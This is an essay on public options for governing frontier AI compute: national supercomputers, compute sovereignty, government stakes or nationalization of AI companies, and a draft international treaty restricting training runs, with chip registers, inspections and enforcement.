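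India shows that a government can influence how computing power is allocated without owning much of it. Private companies own the chips, and the ministry pays up to 40% of the cost for projects it approves. The price in 2025 was about 65 rupees per chip-hour, less than a dollar. But if a supplier leaves the scheme, its chips are no longer available through it.

All these programs are small next to the leading private clusters. Colossus 1, the SpaceX cluster that Anthropic rents, has about 40 times as many chips as Isambard-AI and nine times as many as JUPITER. Isambard-AI would need about 54 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and almost 18 months to perform 10^26, the American threshold, if it ran at 40% of its peak speed and did nothing else.

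A cluster of that size is still useful for testing models and for safety research. Britain promised its AI Security Institute (AISI) priority access to the national machines. A public owner can also set conditions in its terms of use, such as requiring users to keep training logs or deposit hashes of the data, without waiting for a new statute.

A government that owns a supercomputer gains no power over anyone who computes elsewhere, and it buys from the same few suppliers as everyone else. A British minister could shut down Isambard-AI but could not make Nvidia deliver a replacement. The American research program depends partly on donations from companies that the government may want to regulate.

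### What "compute sovereignty" means

Many governments justify public clusters as a way to gain "compute sovereignty". Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide this vague term into three levels: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. An Amazon data center in Frankfurt full of Nvidia chips is on German territory, but its owner and chip supplier are both American. Isambard-AI is in Britain and British-owned, but uses chips from an American company.

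The study covered nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or groups of linked data centers. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were in only 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The count excludes private and military clusters, so a country missing from the list may still have some capacity.

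Building data centers at home solves only the territorial part of the problem. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. American law can apply to those operators wherever their data centers are. Washington can therefore influence chips that have already left the country, which is an advantage over export controls. The host country, however, faces the risk that a foreign government could order the operator to hand over data or cut off a customer.

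One response is to exclude foreign operators from sensitive work. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty requirements and, according to Tech Policy Press, aims to keep non-EU providers away from the infrastructure for sensitive workloads. Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI also sell "sovereign" packages, but Stanford HAI finds that these often change the form of a country's dependence. The customer may gain control over where data is stored but still need the vendor's updates and spare parts.

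Brookings (2026) considers full independence impractical and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on at each layer and finds more than one supplier. *Programmable Sovereignty* adds that a country needs some pooled computing power of its own, because a foreign supplier can ignore the rules of a country that has no alternative. The need for an alternative is the best argument for clusters of the present size. JUPITER could not keep up with the leading developers, but it could run several hundred copies of an open-weight model, perhaps enough to keep hospitals and ministries working if a foreign company withdrew its service.

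### Public shares in AI companies

Governments could instead take stakes in the companies that already have the models. In 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Sam Altman wants rivals to contribute 5% each to a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil money. Creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress. When TIME asked President Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration.

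A 5% stake would give the public a financial return but almost no control. The government's stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). By contrast, the "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries no ordinary ownership but lets the government veto decisions such as closing a plant. A golden share in an AI developer could require official consent before the company published a model's weights or sold itself to a foreign buyer. A few veto rights like these would do more for safety than a large passive holding.

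Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership of AI companies to bring both money and control. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Sanders) describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales, so a developer with no sales would be exempt, as it would be under several of the revenue tests in frontier AI laws. The companies would probably challenge the tax in court as a taking of property without compensation.

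Critics quoted by Thubron object that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. This conflict would be serious, because an official who ordered a pause would also be cutting the value of the public's shares. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. A company with such commitments needs growing sales, which a pause would threaten.

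### Nationalization and a single government project

Full nationalization has support on the left. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party confuses public ownership with keeping data under Italian control, which private Italian companies could also do. The article also reports that Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, suspects AI companies talk about government involvement because they want to shift their legal liabilities and steady their finances.

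R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and describes calls for it as a pattern that accompanies every major technological revolution. The pattern is real, but governments have sometimes acted on such calls. From 1946 to 1964, for example, the US government owned all the fissionable material in the country.

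An American president would need authority from Congress to seize OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman needed such authority to take over steel mills during the Korean War. The government would also owe the owners compensation, which could approach $3 trillion at valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. It would get the weights, the staff and the contracts, but few chips, since both companies rent most of their hardware. To control the computing power as well, it would have to take over cloud companies or keep paying them.

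Other proposals would put all the most advanced AI work in one project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. A single project would have fewer sites to guard and no domestic rival to race against, but it would probably speed up the race with China. To avoid such a race, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 that a multinational consortium, MAGIC, be the only organization allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

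### A draft treaty, step by step

International proposals range from a shared laboratory to an inspectorate. Ansari lists several, including an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would stop the development of such AI, potentially for decades.

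The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work.

Within 120 days, each country must find every set of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It must give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Owners retain their chips and can keep using them, remotely if necessary.

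The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. At 50% of peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24, so small undeclared clusters are of little use for a forbidden training run. But a single server with eight Nvidia B200s has more computing power than 16 H100s, so many university laboratories would have to declare their machines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

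**Monitoring.** Before a run in the middle band, the developer must show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and the code may use only methods on an approved list. Operators of declared facilities also accept cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off.

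A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The draft's weak point is that its council needs consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The draft takes the idea of inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. Copying that rule wouldn't help a council with two members. Letting each country demand a fixed number of inspections without a vote would work better. Even under the convention's rule, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

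**Response to breach.** An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence may take "protective actions", which include seizing chips, bombing data centers and sabotage by hacking. That member must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

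The consensus rule protects the United States and China here too, the two countries that matter most, because neither would vote to condemn itself. Enforcing the treaty between them therefore depends on threats, and both have nuclear weapons. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would not extend that right to an attack on a data center that might produce something dangerous years later. A country outside the treaty has not agreed to its terms and could treat such an attack as an act of war.

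A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but must first remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A great power that had decided to leave is unlikely to do this willingly. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. One is kill switches that let each side shut down the other's clusters. Another, close to international custody, is to keep important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them.

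### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear inspection shows that countries will accept highly intrusive monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, can be made in only a few plants.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, which largely determines whether someone could make a bomb from it. But the same AI chip can be used both to train a forbidden model and to answer customers' questions. Someone who steals a model's weights also has the finished model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium to build the bomb.

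Uranium doesn't become more potent every year, either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took the full 10^24 operations would take:

10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

That is barely above the level at which monitoring starts. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and has officials interview researchers and track where they work. These provisions are its most intrusive and, in the United States, the hardest to defend under the First Amendment.

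The NPT also lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and concentrates its inspections on everyone else. An AI treaty would have to inspect the two leading AI countries first. The US-Soviet arms treaties are a better precedent for that, since each side opened its own missile sites to the other. But inspectors could count missiles, while secure devices for counting the operations AI chips perform are still years away.

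The draft restricts training but mostly leaves the use of existing models alone, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assessment may already be out of date. AISI wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If existing models can do much of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor what those models work on, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive.

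### Where governments stand

No government has adopted anything like this draft. The main official initiative is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on November 30, 2026, for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and that leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027.

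The guardrails do not mention a register of chips, a compute limit or a right to enter a data center. They are closer to the disclosure and audit rules of the American state laws than to arms control, which makes agreement easier. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) found no language of race or rivalry in the AI passages of 71 official G20 documents. In November 2025 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact with human oversight and auditable systems (Telegraph India, *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). But the G20's AI principles of 2019 are not binding, and governments give up little by using polite language. China proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in 2025, but that is a much smaller step than admitting American inspectors.

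The United States is the main obstacle to international control. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Congress could pass a domestic AI law over a veto, but it can't make a president negotiate a treaty. Unless Trump changes his mind, a binding agreement with China is therefore unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could meanwhile strengthen export controls, which would improve the American position if talks began. Stronger controls might also convince China that the real aim is to hold it back.

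### Power in companies and power in states

Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan is authoritarian by comparing it with private development, where voters can't remove a company's chief executive. If a private company builds superintelligence, they write, perhaps one to ten people will control it, with little public oversight.

That is a good argument against leaving companies alone, but a weaker one for handing their models to a government. A government already has police, courts and an army. If it had owned Anthropic when the Pentagon demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, the managers could have resigned in protest, but the government would have kept the model. Elections are a check only if the people in power can't use the model to influence them, and a single national project would leave no rival developer to notice if they did.

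An international body would be harder for one government to misuse, because officials from rival countries would have to cooperate in the misuse. The need for rivals to cooperate could also easily deadlock the body. The draft treaty limits the danger of concentration by leaving chips with many owners and letting inspectors forbid some uses but not direct the rest. Within a country, public clusters for independent testers and golden shares with a few defined vetoes would follow the same principle, and neither requires the government to run a frontier developer.
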